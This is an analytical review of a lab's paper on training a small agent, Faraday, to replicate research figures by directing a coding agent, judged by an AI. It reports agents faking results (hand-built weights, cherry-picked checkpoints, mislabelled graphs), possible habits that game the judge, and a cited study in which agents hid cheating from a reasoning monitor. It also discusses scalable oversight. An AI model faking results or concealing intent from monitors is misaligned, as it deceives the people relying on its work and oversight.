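Inherent trained Faraday with a modified version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares the scores of several attempts at the same task.

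Each training step goes as follows:

1. The software chooses ten of the 242 training tasks, spread evenly across the papers' publication years. It does not repeat a task until it has used all the others.
2. The Faraday agent attempts each task eight times, which makes 80 rollouts.
3. The judge scores each rollout from 0 to 1.
4. The software compares each score with the scores of the other seven rollouts of the same task. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
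5. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens it wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

If R_i is the score of rollout i, its advantage is

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Researchers call the average in this formula a leave-one-out baseline, because it leaves out the rollout's own score. Suppose the eight scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3.

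| Score | Number of rollouts | Average of the other seven | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.457 | +0.343 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.486 | +0.114 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.514 | −0.114 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.529 | −0.229 |

The best rollout has an advantage of about 0.34, so training makes its tokens more likely. The three average rollouts have no effect. Each rollout is compared only with others on the same task, so a score of 0.4 can still have a large positive advantage if the task is hard and the other attempts scored 0.2.

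One difference is that standard GRPO, as set out in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), subtracts the average of all eight scores, including the rollout's own, which would give the best rollout an advantage of 0.30 instead of 0.34. The effect is small, because with eight rollouts, leaving out the rollout's own score only multiplies every advantage by 8/7.

Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, which can matter a lot when the judge is noisy. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best rollout's advantage becomes 2.1. If the scores were ten times closer together, with a best score of 0.53 and a worst of 0.48, the advantage would still be 2.1, even though the judge's random errors might explain the whole difference. Without the division, it would be only 0.03. The leave-one-out method that Inherent cites skips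 the division, but Inherent does not say whether it did the same.

### Limits on each update

The judge's scores are imperfect, so training that changed the model a lot after each step could quickly ruin it. Inherent set several limits to prevent this.

**Clipping.** The software stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change is large enough. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. The token contributes

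$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.85,\,1.35)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.85 with 0.85 and any ratio above 1.35 with 1.35. In a good rollout, there is nothing more to gain once a token is 1.35 times as likely as before. In a bad one, the pressure stops once its probability has fallen to 0.85 of the original. The higher upper limit comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and *AgentMath* (2025) uses the same idea to help a model learn from unlikely but important tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.35% before clipping takes effect, compared with 1.15% if both limits were 0.15 away from 1.

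Inherent gave every token the same weight by using the DAPO rule, whose formula appears in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so a token in a short rollout counts for more than one in a long rollout. Under the DAPO rule, a rollout of 40,000 tokens has four times as much influence as one of 10,000 with the same advantage.

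**A penalty for drifting from the base model.** The software subtracts a small amount from the objective as the model's predictions move away from the original Qwen model's. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both leave out this penalty to encourage exploration. Their problems have answers that a program can check, whereas Inherent's judge can be wrong, so it makes sense for Inherent to be more cautious.

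Inherent used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small sets of additional ones alongside them. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 parameters, LoRA at Inherent's setting would train two strips of 5,000 by 128, which together contain about 5% as many parameters.

Attempts take up to an hour, so the training software updates the model without waiting for all of them to finish. One group of chips runs new attempts while another trains on earlier ones, and the first group receives new parameters as they become available, even in the middle of an attempt. Early and late turns in the same attempt may therefore come from slightly different versions of the model. To limit the effect of this, Inherent restricts how many updates old an attempt can be. It also ignores any token whose probability in the training software is too far from its probability in the software that generated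 it.

### Credit for individual turns

GRPO normally gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. This is crude for an hour of work, which can include both clever tests and pointless searches, whatever the overall quality of the attempt. From step 491 of training, Inherent had the judge weight individual turns as well as score the whole rollout.

The software rescales the judge's weights so that they change how the credit is distributed but not the total. If turn k has n_k tokens and a final weight of u_k, then

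$$\sum_k u_k n_k=\sum_k n_k$$

Suppose a rollout has three turns and the judge gives them raw weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each turn's raw weight by its number of tokens and adding the results gives 800. The rollout has 1,000 tokens, so the software multiplies each weight by 1,000 ÷ 800, or 1.25. The last column shows the advantage of 0.343 from the earlier example multiplied by each final weight.

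| Turn | Tokens | Raw weight | Final weight | Weight × tokens | Advantage for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 | 250 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | 1.25 | 375 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 375 | 0.214 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 1,000 | |

The judge does this three times for each rollout, and the software averages the weights for each turn.

Inherent examined the weights on 577,585 turns, about 50 per rollout. Turns in the early and middle parts of a rollout received more weight, which makes sense because an agent usually chooses its experiment then. Turns that sent a request to Codex also received more weight, so the training had a stronger effect on how the agent delegates.

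A weakness of the method is that a positive weight can strengthen or weaken the effect of the advantage but can't reverse it, so a bad turn in a good rollout still becomes slightly more likely. The problem is worse for a good turn in a bad rollout. The judge sees only one rollout at a time, so it can't account for whether the rollout's score will be above or below the group average. If it gives the heaviest weight to a clever test in a rollout that scores 0.5, and the other seven rollouts average 0.6, the advantage is negative and training discourages the clever test more than anything else in the rollout.

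The weights make more sense if the judge marks the turns that most affected the outcome, whether they helped or hurt. In a bad rollout, the heaviest weight should then go to the decision that ruined it. Inherent describes the weights as "attributing credit", which leaves it unclear whether the judge works this way. Inherent also notes that another team used a similar method in 2026 for models that search for information, and reported negative results.

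### The five stages of training

Inherent changed the method several times during training, to save money, to make the tasks gradually harder and to keep the process stable.

| Stage | Steps | Coding agent | Time per attempt | Judge scores per attempt | Credit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1–100 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | Same for every turn | Lower-precision arithmetic when generating attempts |
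| II | 101–382 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | Same for every turn | Higher precision, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) twice as high |
| III | 383–489 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 1 | Same for every turn | None |
| IV | 491–635 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | Weighted by turn | None |
| V | 636–659 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | Weighted by turn | Corrected captions in 17% of tasks |

Inherent's list skips step 490, probably by mistake.

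Training ran for 659 steps of ten tasks each, or about 27 passes through the 242 tasks in the training set. The agent made eight attempts each time a task came up, for a total of about 53,000 attempts, or nearly 220 per task. If every attempt had used all its time, the total would have been about 37,000 hours, or more than four years. Inherent could finish much sooner because it ran many attempts at once.

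Attempting the same tasks many times could teach an agent the details of those papers instead of a general skill. The agent carries no notes between attempts, but its parameters could still store what worked on a task. The held-out tasks matter because scores on the training tasks alone can't show how much the agent learned about replication in general.

Inherent presents its recipe for stable training as a combination of rubrics, averaging three judge scores, and weighting the turns. The averaging and weighting applied to only the last quarter of the steps. Nobody has shown that the full recipe works from the start, and another lab repeating the result would probably have to make the same changes in the same order.

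### Removing parts of the method

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. In the first ablation, Inherent took a late version of the Faraday agent and continued its training without turn-level credit. The average score collapsed after about 50 steps, whereas it kept rising when training continued with turn-level credit.

Around the same time, the model's choice of tokens became much more random and then much less varied. The version that generated rollouts and the version in training also began to assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and the gap eventually grew about a hundredfold. Inherent says that a growing gap of this kind often comes before a collapse.

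This suggests that turn-level credit helped late in training. It was not essential earlier, since the agent had already completed about 490 steps without it. Inherent did not report a similar test of the three judge scores, so their contribution to stability is unknown.

In the other ablation, Inherent trained the original Qwen model without access to Codex, so it had to write all the code itself. It scored lower than the Faraday agent at the same number of steps, even though it had an hour for each attempt and the Faraday agent had only 30 minutes at that stage. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

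Inherent concludes that a model that writes its own code probably has a lower ceiling than one that directs a coding agent. That is plausible, but the collapse makes it hard to tell what the ceiling was. The comparison was also uneven because the version without Codex used the settings from the end of the Faraday agent's training, while the Faraday agent had reached the same step using several earlier sets of settings. If the late settings included turn-level credit, as the list of stages implies, turn-level credit did not prevent the collapse.

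Unsurprisingly, a 27-billion-parameter model does better with help from a stronger coding agent. The experiment shows that Codex helps the Faraday agent, but measuring what the Faraday agent adds would require a comparison with Codex working alone.

Inherent does not mention repeating either ablation, and training runs can differ by chance. Suppose turn-level credit made no difference and every run had a 50% chance of collapsing. The run without it would still collapse and the run with it survive in one experiment out of four. With three runs of each kind, the chance of all three collapsing without turn-level credit and none collapsing with it would be 1 in 64.

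Inherent's main run shows that a model of this size can get through 659 steps of training with an AI judge, more than 270 of them on hour-long tasks. One collapse without turn-level credit shows that training can fail without it, but not how often, or how much turn-level credit lowers the failure rate. Repeating the shorter experiment would take fairly little compute, since the collapse took only about 50 steps.

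### Swapping in a stronger coding agent

Using GPT-5.4 mini for the first 382 steps saved money, but it could have taught the Faraday agent habits that suited only a weaker coding agent. For example, Faraday might have learned to ask for very simple programs and never discovered that a better coding agent could handle harder ones.

Inherent gave the 68 held-out tasks to the last version of Faraday trained only with GPT-5.4 mini. Faraday attempted each task four times with GPT-5.4 mini as its coding agent and four times with GPT-5.5. Its average score was higher with GPT-5.5, without further training.

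This lowers the cost of the method, because a lab can do much of the training with a cheap coding agent and switch to a better one later. Inherent hopes that one trained agent could keep up with new coding agents this way, at least for some time. However, the test covered only one switch, between two OpenAI models in the same Codex harness. The Faraday agent has not practiced with Anthropic's Claude Code, which might respond differently to the same requests.

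The result is also little evidence for Inherent's claim that the Faraday agent's skills "compound with advances in frontier coding models". A better coding agent would probably raise the score of almost any model that used it, including the original Qwen model. To test the claim, Inherent could run both the trained and the untrained model with each coding agent. The claim would be supported if training added, for example, 0.05 to the average score with GPT-5.4 mini and 0.10 with GPT-5.5. If training added 0.05 with both, the skills would be worth the same with either coding agent. If it added less with GPT-5.5, the better coding agent would be starting to make the training unnecessary.

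## How well Faraday replicates research

In its main test, Inherent compared the trained Faraday agent, which used GPT-5.5 in Codex as its tool, with GPT-5.5 alone in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code. Inherent reports that Faraday beat both on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

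### The comparison with Claude and GPT-5.5

Every agent had the same materials, instructions, time limit and share of a chip. Inherent ran each agent eight times on every task, and the same AI judge scored all the attempts. Inherent set both rivals and Faraday's coding agent to "extra high" effort, which lets a model reason longer before it acts.

Faraday beat both Claude and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, or about 41. If no two of the agents were especially alike, three equally good agents would each lead on about a third of the tasks, and 60% is well above that. If Claude and GPT-5.5 did well and badly on exactly the same tasks, beating both would be no harder than beating one, and an equally good agent would do it half the time. In that case, luck alone would produce a result at least as good as Faraday's about 6% of the time. The share expected by chance is probably lower than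 a half, since Faraday also has something in common with GPT-5.5, which writes its code.

The 73% is weaker evidence because it comes from tasks that Faraday attempted nearly 220 times each during training. Neither rival had any practice with Inherent's tasks or judge.

Faraday's average lead on held-out tasks is modest. Inherent does not specify whether the 6% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If Claude averaged 0.50, for example, Faraday would average 0.53 if the increase is relative and 0.56 if it is in percentage points. The overall score is the average of five scores, so an agent could gain 0.06 by raising one of them by 0.3.

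Faraday's lead comes from many tasks, not just a few high scores. Inherent plotted the share of tasks on which each agent's average score reached a given level. Faraday had the largest share at every level on training tasks and at almost every level on held-out tasks. It also had fewer very poor results. It led in every research topic, most clearly in meta-learning, structural biology and materials science. The rival agents did worst on papers about language models and best on papers about older machine learning methods and statistics.

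Inherent argues that Faraday must have learned a transferable way of working, because the held-out papers come from fields it never trained on. The 60% figure partly supports this, but the held-out papers all apply AI to science, and many of their experiments involve training a neural network on scientific data. They are closer to the training tasks than a chemistry experiment in a laboratory would be.

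Inherent has much less support for the claim, made in its August post, that Faraday "struggles less with recent research" and applies its skills to work that the base model had not seen. i-SCOOP repeated this as a sign that Faraday had not simply memorised papers. But Inherent's graph of scores by publication year covers only the training tasks. Even if the base Qwen model had never seen the newest of those papers, Faraday had worked on them repeatedly.

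### What the training added

The comparison with the original Qwen model is the clearest evidence that training worked. Inherent ran that model in the same harness as Faraday, with the same access to GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the only difference was Faraday's training on replication. The original model scored lower than every other agent in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 working alone.

GPT-5.5 produced worse results with an untrained small model in charge of it than it did alone, but better results after the small model was trained.

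This does not show that a small trained model is the best choice for directing Codex. A second copy of GPT-5.5, or Claude, could do it with the same instructions. If that pair matched Faraday's score, the benefit would come from dividing the work between a planner and a coder, which a lab could do without any training. If Faraday still scored higher, Inherent would have much stronger evidence that it had taught the model something that larger models lack.

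### Which scores rose

The judge gave five separate scores, which Inherent reports only for the training tasks. On those tasks, Faraday did better than its rivals on experimental effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity. It roughly matched Claude on scientific integrity and on implementation fidelity, which is whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.

These scores only partly support Inherent's description of Faraday as "a more rigorous scientist". Faraday ran more thorough experiments than Claude and got results closer to the published ones, but Claude did about as well at running the right experiment and doing so honestly, and rigour depends heavily on both. The scores support the description better when Faraday is compared with GPT-5.5 alone, because Inherent names only Claude as Faraday's equal on those last two measures.

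The gain in effort also raises the simpler possibility that training mainly taught Faraday to keep working. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Inherent tried to improve GPT-5.5 by rewriting its instructions.

### Trying to match Faraday with a better prompt

To test whether Faraday's advantage came from a few good habits that could be written into a prompt, Inherent ran 24 rounds of automatic prompt optimisation for GPT-5.5. In each round, GPT-5.5 in Codex attempted ten training tasks eight times each. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed all the attempts so far and the judge's feedback, and rewrote the prompt for the next round.

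The final prompt did not perform meaningfully better than the original, so Faraday kept its lead. Inherent concludes that prompting does not seem able to produce the gain that training did.

The final prompt includes sensible instructions to run the paper's real method instead of a stand-in, repeat experiments at least three times, and report an honest failure instead of adjusting the experiment until the result matches the paper's. It also includes a complaint that agents were handing in work with more than 40 minutes left, which it labels the "most-ignored rule". GPT-5.5 had apparently kept stopping early after being told not to.

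Faraday's advantage may therefore come partly from working longer. An agent that works for 55 minutes can fix errors and repeat experiments that an agent that stops after 20 minutes never gets to. Inherent could test this with a short program that keeps telling GPT-5.5 to improve its work until the hour is nearly over. Knowing when a result needs more work is a useful research skill, but a lab may not need 659 training steps to make a coding agent use its time.

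Another obvious flaw in the prompt is that its first instruction for the task is to open the reference figure, which Inherent had removed. Claude probably made this mistake because it wrote the prompt using feedback from a judge that could see the original figure. The prompt's later advice to follow the target figure's axes and legend has the same problem.

The search was also small, with 1,920 attempts compared with about 53,000 in Faraday's training, and Inherent did not optimise Claude's prompt in the same way. The experiment shows that one automatic method failed to improve one rival. Someone experienced in running Codex might write a better prompt.

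### Two replications in detail

To understand the scores, researchers at Inherent read the attempts on which Faraday outscored its best rival by the most. They noticed that Faraday more often built the mechanism an experiment was meant to test, and that it reproduced more of the original experiment. One example from the training tasks and one from the held-out tasks illustrate these differences.

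The **Darwin-Gödel Machine** (2025) is a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round, it picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions join the archive, so later rounds can build on any of them, including some that did not look like the best at the time.

The missing figure shows whether the improvements found this way are general. The original researchers took agents that the system had produced and tried them with different language models, problem sets and programming languages. If the improvements were only tricks for the original problems, they should have disappeared.

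Faraday built a version of the whole process. It created an archive of modified agents, selected the best one the search found, and tested it in the new settings. The rival skipped the search and hard-coded an agent, treated it as the one the search would have found, and tested how well it transferred.

The question was whether improvements discovered by self-modification carry over, and the rival had not discovered any. Its graph could look as convincing as the original, because a well-written agent may work in many settings, but even a perfect match would not test the paper's claim.

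**GNoME** is a Google DeepMind project that used AI to search for new crystals. It included a model that predicts the forces on atoms in a material. The missing figure shows that this model does better on unfamiliar materials if it first trains on more data. The figure also includes a robustness test, in which the researchers train the model further on atoms at a low temperature and then test it at a high one. Hot atoms move farther from their usual positions, so the model has to predict forces in arrangements unlike those it has just learned from.

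Faraday repeated the experiment five times for each amount of training data and showed how much the results varied. Training a neural network involves random choices, so a single run can make a larger dataset look better or worse than it is. In its best attempt, GPT-5.5 working alone ran the experiment once for each amount and gave no measure of uncertainty.

The difference in the temperature test was more serious. Faraday trained at low temperature and tested at high temperature, as the paper describes. GPT-5.5 labelled its graph as if it had done the same, but its code produced both sets of data in a single call to a generator with no temperature setting.

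A reader who saw only the two graphs could easily miss this, which is a good reason to use a judge that reads the code. Inherent found similar contrasts elsewhere. In one, involving LSTM networks, GPT-5.5 steered a network towards the expected answer. In a replication of a chemistry paper, Faraday built a model that could generate new molecules, while GPT-5.5 simplified the method so much that every molecule in its figure came from the existing dataset.

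These cases are good evidence that Faraday can do careful work that its rivals sometimes fail to do, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because Inherent chose them from Faraday's largest wins. At least one rival matched or beat Faraday on about 40% of the held-out tasks, and in its largest losses Faraday may have taken shortcuts that Claude avoided.

Inherent's claim that Faraday has "learned to value insights intrinsically" has a similar problem. Inherent chose nine held-out tasks at random, took the best of Faraday's eight attempts at each and had the judge score the successive graphs Faraday saved during the hour. The best score so far rose in steps, and Claude Opus 5 described the insight behind each step. But the best score so far can never fall, and choosing the best attempts favours those that improved. A graph of the best attempts by GPT-5.5 alone might look much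 the same. The data show that Faraday improves its work without being told its score, but any competent agent has to do that.

### Tasks with altered papers

Faraday might do well partly because the models behind it remember famous results. To test Faraday on unpublished results, Inherent had Claude Opus 4.8 alter ten papers, five from the training set and five from the held-out set. Claude made two versions of each paper, one that kept the claim but moved the experiment to different data or a different environment, and one that kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. It rewrote the figure, caption and text to match.

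| Original claim | Same claim, different data | Changed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a method for training neural networks, becomes unstable at some settings without a correction step | The same, with pictures of clothing instead of handwritten digits | Training works just as well without the step |
| Machine learning predicts a molecule's energy much better than standard approximations do | The same, with a different database of molecules | Machine learning does no better, however much data it has |
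| AI agents learn to communicate usefully only if they get a reward for influencing one another | The same, in two different games | The reward makes no difference |

Faraday's average score over eight attempts was higher than that of GPT-5.5 alone on 19 of these 20 tasks. An equally good agent would win about ten on average. The result is useful evidence against the idea that Faraday relies on remembered results. Inherent did not run Claude on these tasks, although Claude was the stronger rival in the main comparison.

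The ten tasks with changed claims are hard to interpret because many of the new claims are probably false. If the original Adam paper is right, an agent that repeats the experiment properly should find that the correction step matters at some settings, and should report that its results contradict the altered paper. But an agent could also produce a graph that matches the altered paper by testing only settings where the step makes no difference. Inherent's rubrics usually give credit for both a matching result and an honest account of a mismatch, so readers can't tell from a higher score which of the two an agent produced.

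Inherent acknowledges that nobody has checked the judge against human opinion on altered papers, but still suggests that "in a weak sense" Faraday innovates better than GPT-5.5 as well as replicating better. Even this claim is too strong, because the altered paper still gives the agent the question, the method and the expected answer.

### Experiments at full size

Faraday trained on attempts of at most an hour, and most modern experiments take longer. Inherent therefore chose eight figures that an agent could replicate at their original size with no more than eight hours and eight B300 chips. Five came from papers that apply AI to science and three from machine learning papers. None was among Faraday's training tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how much time and computing power each figure needed, and Inherent doubled Faraday's context window.

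Faraday had a higher average score than Claude and beat it on five of the eight tasks. Each agent had only one attempt at each task. If the two were equally good, the chance of Faraday winning at least five would be

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{56+28+8+1}{256}\approx 36\%$$

So the result gives almost no reason to think that Faraday is better than Claude at this scale. It is stronger evidence that Faraday can work at this scale at all. An agent trained on short tasks might have lost track of its plan or filled its context window after two or three hours, but Faraday did about as well as one of the best coding agents of the time.

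Three of the eight papers were published after the training cutoffs of Claude, GPT-5.5 and the original Qwen model, so none of these models could have memorized their results. Testing on more such papers would be the best protection against memorized answers. Inherent says it would also need to compare the judge with human experts on these longer experiments before making a stronger claim.

### What human experts preferred

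All the results so far depend on an AI judge, so Inherent also had eleven experts rank attempts. They produced 41 rankings covering 29 tasks, with the same instructions and kinds of material as in Inherent's study of the judge. Each ranking compared one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by GPT-5.5 alone, and the experts were not told which was which.

| Result of the ranking | Share of the 41 rankings | Expected if the experts had no preference |
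|---|---|---|
| Faraday above Claude | 80% | 50% |
| Faraday above GPT-5.5 alone | 88% | 50% |
| Faraday above both | 71% | 33% |

Inherent reports that all three results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). But it used only sets of three attempts, one from each agent, in which the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. With eight attempts from each agent, each task has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sets, so even a task on which Faraday usually did worse could include a set in which it had a large lead.

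The study therefore tests only whether experts agree when the judge gives Faraday a clear win, and they usually do. Inherent says the design cannot show whether people prefer Faraday on average, and that showing this would take a larger study with randomly chosen tasks.

The study also leaves out the opposite case, in which the judge gives a rival a clear win. If experts agreed with the judge 71% of the time when it favoured Faraday but 90% when it favoured Claude, that would suggest some of Faraday's large leads were mistakes in its favour. Equal rates would be reassuring. Checking this with another 41 rankings would cost £6,150 before bonuses, at the £150 Inherent paid for each.

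The experts may also have been able to tell the agents apart, because Faraday's record shows it repeatedly sending requests to another agent, whereas the rivals write their own code. Some experts came from the researchers' professional networks and might have guessed which agent Inherent had built. This probably matters less than the choice of attempts, since the experts had to justify each ranking with something specific they had seen.

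Inherent also asked authors from four of the original papers to comment on Faraday's replication of one of their figures. The papers were on predicting molecular energies, designing molecules, the general-purpose agent Gato and The AI Scientist. One author praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and another found that the agent had followed one of the paper's equations more closely. But one author thought the chosen problem was "probably too easy", another called a paragraph of the write-up "particularly bad", and there was a complaint that the code was needlessly complicated.

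These comments are valuable because the authors know which details matter. An author can see at once that a simplified problem no longer tests the original idea, while a judge working from a rubric might accept it. But four figures is a small sample, and the authors did not compare Faraday's work with Claude's or with that of GPT-5.5 alone.

### Objections to the evaluation

The most serious objection is that the same judge provided the training signal and the final scores. Suppose this judge gives slightly higher marks to write-ups with a long discussion of limitations. Over tens of thousands of attempts, training would encourage Faraday to write such discussions, and its scores would rise even if its experiments stayed the same. Claude and GPT-5.5 were not trained on this judge's scores. The held-out tasks do not remove Faraday's advantage, because the papers are new but the judge is the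 same and the rubrics are written in the same way.

Inherent has two partial answers. It hid the rubrics from Faraday during training, and it argues that a judge looking back over a whole attempt is harder to exploit than a fixed test. Hiding a rubric stops an agent from following the criteria one by one, but reinforcement learning can still teach it the habits the judge rewards, because those habits raise its scores. The human study offers some reassurance that Faraday's largest leads reflect better work, but little evidence about the many small leads that also count towards the 60%.

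Inherent could resolve much of this question without new experiments by rescoring the attempts it already has. The three agents each made eight attempts at each of 68 held-out tasks, for a total of 1,632. The rescoring could use a judge built on another company's model and rubrics from a different source. If Faraday still led, its lead would be much harder to attribute to its work suiting one particular judge.

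A second concern is that GPT-5.5 powers the judge, writes Faraday's code and is also one of Faraday's rivals. Language models sometimes rate their own work too highly, so the judge might favour Faraday over Claude. This is a less likely explanation for Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 alone, which produced both its own code and its own write-up. Any such bias was also too small to put GPT-5.5 alone ahead of Claude, which scored higher on average. Inherent does not directly address the overlap, and a different judge would help here too.

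The comparison also gave the agents equal time and the same chip, but Faraday had the Qwen model's reasoning as well as everything GPT-5.5 produced for it. A fairer test of value for money would give each agent the same budget for its models as well as its experiments. GPT-5.5 alone might then run two attempts and submit the better one.

Inherent designed the tasks, chose the papers, built the judge and ran the comparison. This is normal for a company's first paper, and Inherent treated its rivals fairly by giving them their own harnesses and high effort settings. Still, a lab makes many small decisions in developing a test, and it notices problems that hurt its own agent more readily than those that hurt a competitor's. Inherent suggests that a larger set of tasks might let it train an agent general enough for outside tests such as PaperBench. A good result there would be stronger evidence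 than another one on Replica.

Inherent's staff or people they know wrote some of the papers. For instance, Edward Hughes co-wrote one of the altered papers, a 2019 study of communication between AI agents. Inherent says it scored these papers like the rest. These connections are the weakest objection here, because all the agents worked from the same papers and none had access to the staff's private knowledge.

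### What the headlines got wrong

Much of the coverage presented the result as a small model beating much larger ones. *KI-Forscher Faraday* (Schock, 2026) states in its German headline that a small model beats Claude and GPT-5.5. *27 miliard parametrů stačí* (Jarvis AI, 2026) begins its Czech headline with the claim that 27 billion parameters are enough, and its summary states that research does not need a giant model.

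Faraday relied on GPT-5.5 to write and run its code, so the winning system combined a small model with a much larger one. Inherent's results do not show that the small model could win alone. When Inherent trained the same small model without Codex, it scored lower and its training eventually collapsed. The results also don't show that this kind of research has become cheaper, since each Faraday attempt needs both models.

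Inherent's investor, Rosenberg, gave a more accurate account with some of the same emphasis, writing that Faraday outperforms Claude and GPT-5.5 but also explaining that Faraday supervises far larger models. i-SCOOP described this arrangement clearly and warned that Inherent had designed and run the test itself.

DX Today's *Faraday's Bold Claim* (2026) also repeated the 73% figure without its context, giving it as Faraday's win rate on Inherent's own benchmark. The figure applies only to the tasks used in training, and the win rate on unfamiliar papers is 60%.

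i-SCOOP said in August that no independent institution had validated the results. Outsiders would need the trained model to repeat the comparison, but Inherent's post links only to the paper, not to the model's weights, the code or the tasks. The paper's Hugging Face page listed no models or datasets. The paper includes the main prompts, three complete rubrics and the training settings. Another lab could use these to build similar tasks and train its own agent, but that would test Inherent's method without checking Faraday's scores.

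## What the August work shows about oversight and cheating

In the August paper, Inherent also claims that a less powerful model successfully oversaw a more powerful one, that people can read the reasoning of the model in charge, and that judging whole attempts afterwards may give agents less incentive to cheat.

### The hand-built network

The best example of oversight in the paper is an attempt to recreate a missing figure from a 2002 paper on LSTM networks. An LSTM has memory cells, which store values, and gates, which control when those values change or affect the output. The networks in this experiment also have "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the stored values directly. The figure shows trained networks producing a rectangular wave, an output that stays high for a set time, drops for a set time and then repeats. To produce it, a network has to keep time internally.

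The network did not learn the wave on the first try. Codex, working for the trained Faraday agent, tried to solve the problem by building the network by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped this and devised a training method that worked.

Hand-picked weights could have produced a perfect wave, but they would show only that such a network can exist, whereas the original experiment shows that a network can learn the timing. A reader who saw only the graph could not tell whether the weights were learned or hand-picked, so Faraday had to catch the problem in Codex's work.

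GPT-5.5 also failed at first when it attempted the figure alone. It then used the starting weights and extra training objectives to push the network towards the expected wave, and picked a saved version that happened to show the right result.

Faraday's intervention was good, but Inherent found it among Faraday's largest wins, on a task that Faraday had practised many times in training. Codex sees the task's ban on faked results only if Faraday passes it on, so it may have broken the rule without having seen it, and Faraday may have corrected a misunderstanding instead of catching a cheat. GPT-5.5 working alone had the rules, which makes its choice of a favourable version harder to excuse.

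### Overseeing a more capable system

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For example, a programmer can check a short program line by line, but not a million lines that an agent wrote overnight in an unfamiliar field. Researchers want checking methods that stay reliable as the capability gap grows, and one option is to have a weaker, better-understood AI do some of the checking.

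Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls Inherent's set-up "a capabilities-centric version of the scalable oversight problem" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*). This is fair because Inherent measured whether supervision improved the work. A safety test would instead measure whether supervision prevents harm when the stronger system is trying to get something past its supervisor.

Codex had no known reason to deceive Faraday. It followed Faraday's requests, returned a record of its commands and stopped when told to. A system with its own aims might choose what to report, or do good work until a moment when a mistake by the supervisor would matter. Supervising a cooperative tool requires some of the same skills as supervising a deceptive system, such as noticing that a result does not test the claim. But success with a cooperative tool is weak evidence of how often the supervisor would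 miss a deliberate deception.

Other researchers have built some of that conflict into their experiments. In a 2024 study that Inherent cites, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge the arguments of stronger ones. In one version, they randomly assigned the stronger model to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, so the judge could not assume it was right.

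Inherent could run a similar test by planting known faults in some of Codex's work and counting how many Faraday caught. It would also have to count false alarms, since a supervisor that rejected everything would catch every fault. The paper does not report either count, or how often Codex took shortcuts that Faraday missed or even requested.

The supervisor may not stay the weaker model, either. Inherent says its method doesn't require a weaker supervisor, and suggests that a base model ten times larger would give Faraday much stronger abilities. That might make Faraday a better supervisor, but the result would then be less useful as evidence about weak systems overseeing strong ones.

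Rosenberg wrote in August that the work showed Inherent's commitment to "keeping humans firmly in the loop". He added, more cautiously, that the team was investigating how its methods might advance scalable oversight. But no human was in the loop during the replication attempts. Inherent told the agents not to ask for clarification, and people looked at the work only afterwards.

### Reading the supervisor's reasoning

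Because Qwen's weights are open, Inherent runs the Faraday model itself and can read all the reasoning it writes, which helps researchers find out why an attempt went wrong. In the LSTM case, that reasoning could show why Faraday objected to the hand-built network and what it considered doing instead.

Inherent's researchers can read the smaller model's reasoning but not the full reasoning of Codex, the more powerful model, because OpenAI does not expose it. They receive Codex's messages, commands and results. From these they can tell that Codex started to build the network by hand, but not whether it misunderstood the request or knew it was taking a shortcut. They can also inspect Codex's code, which is often enough to find a bad experiment but not to establish why Codex wrote the code.

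Written reasoning can also mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write, and that some can complete complex tasks without writing any (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He was describing models much more capable than Faraday, so his warning applies more to Inherent's future systems.

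Training can make cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded agents for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Inherent gave its judge the full record of each attempt but does not say whether that included Faraday's private reasoning. If it did, the training could have rewarded reasoning that merely looked good, and the reasoning would be less useful as evidence.

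### Judging whole attempts in hindsight

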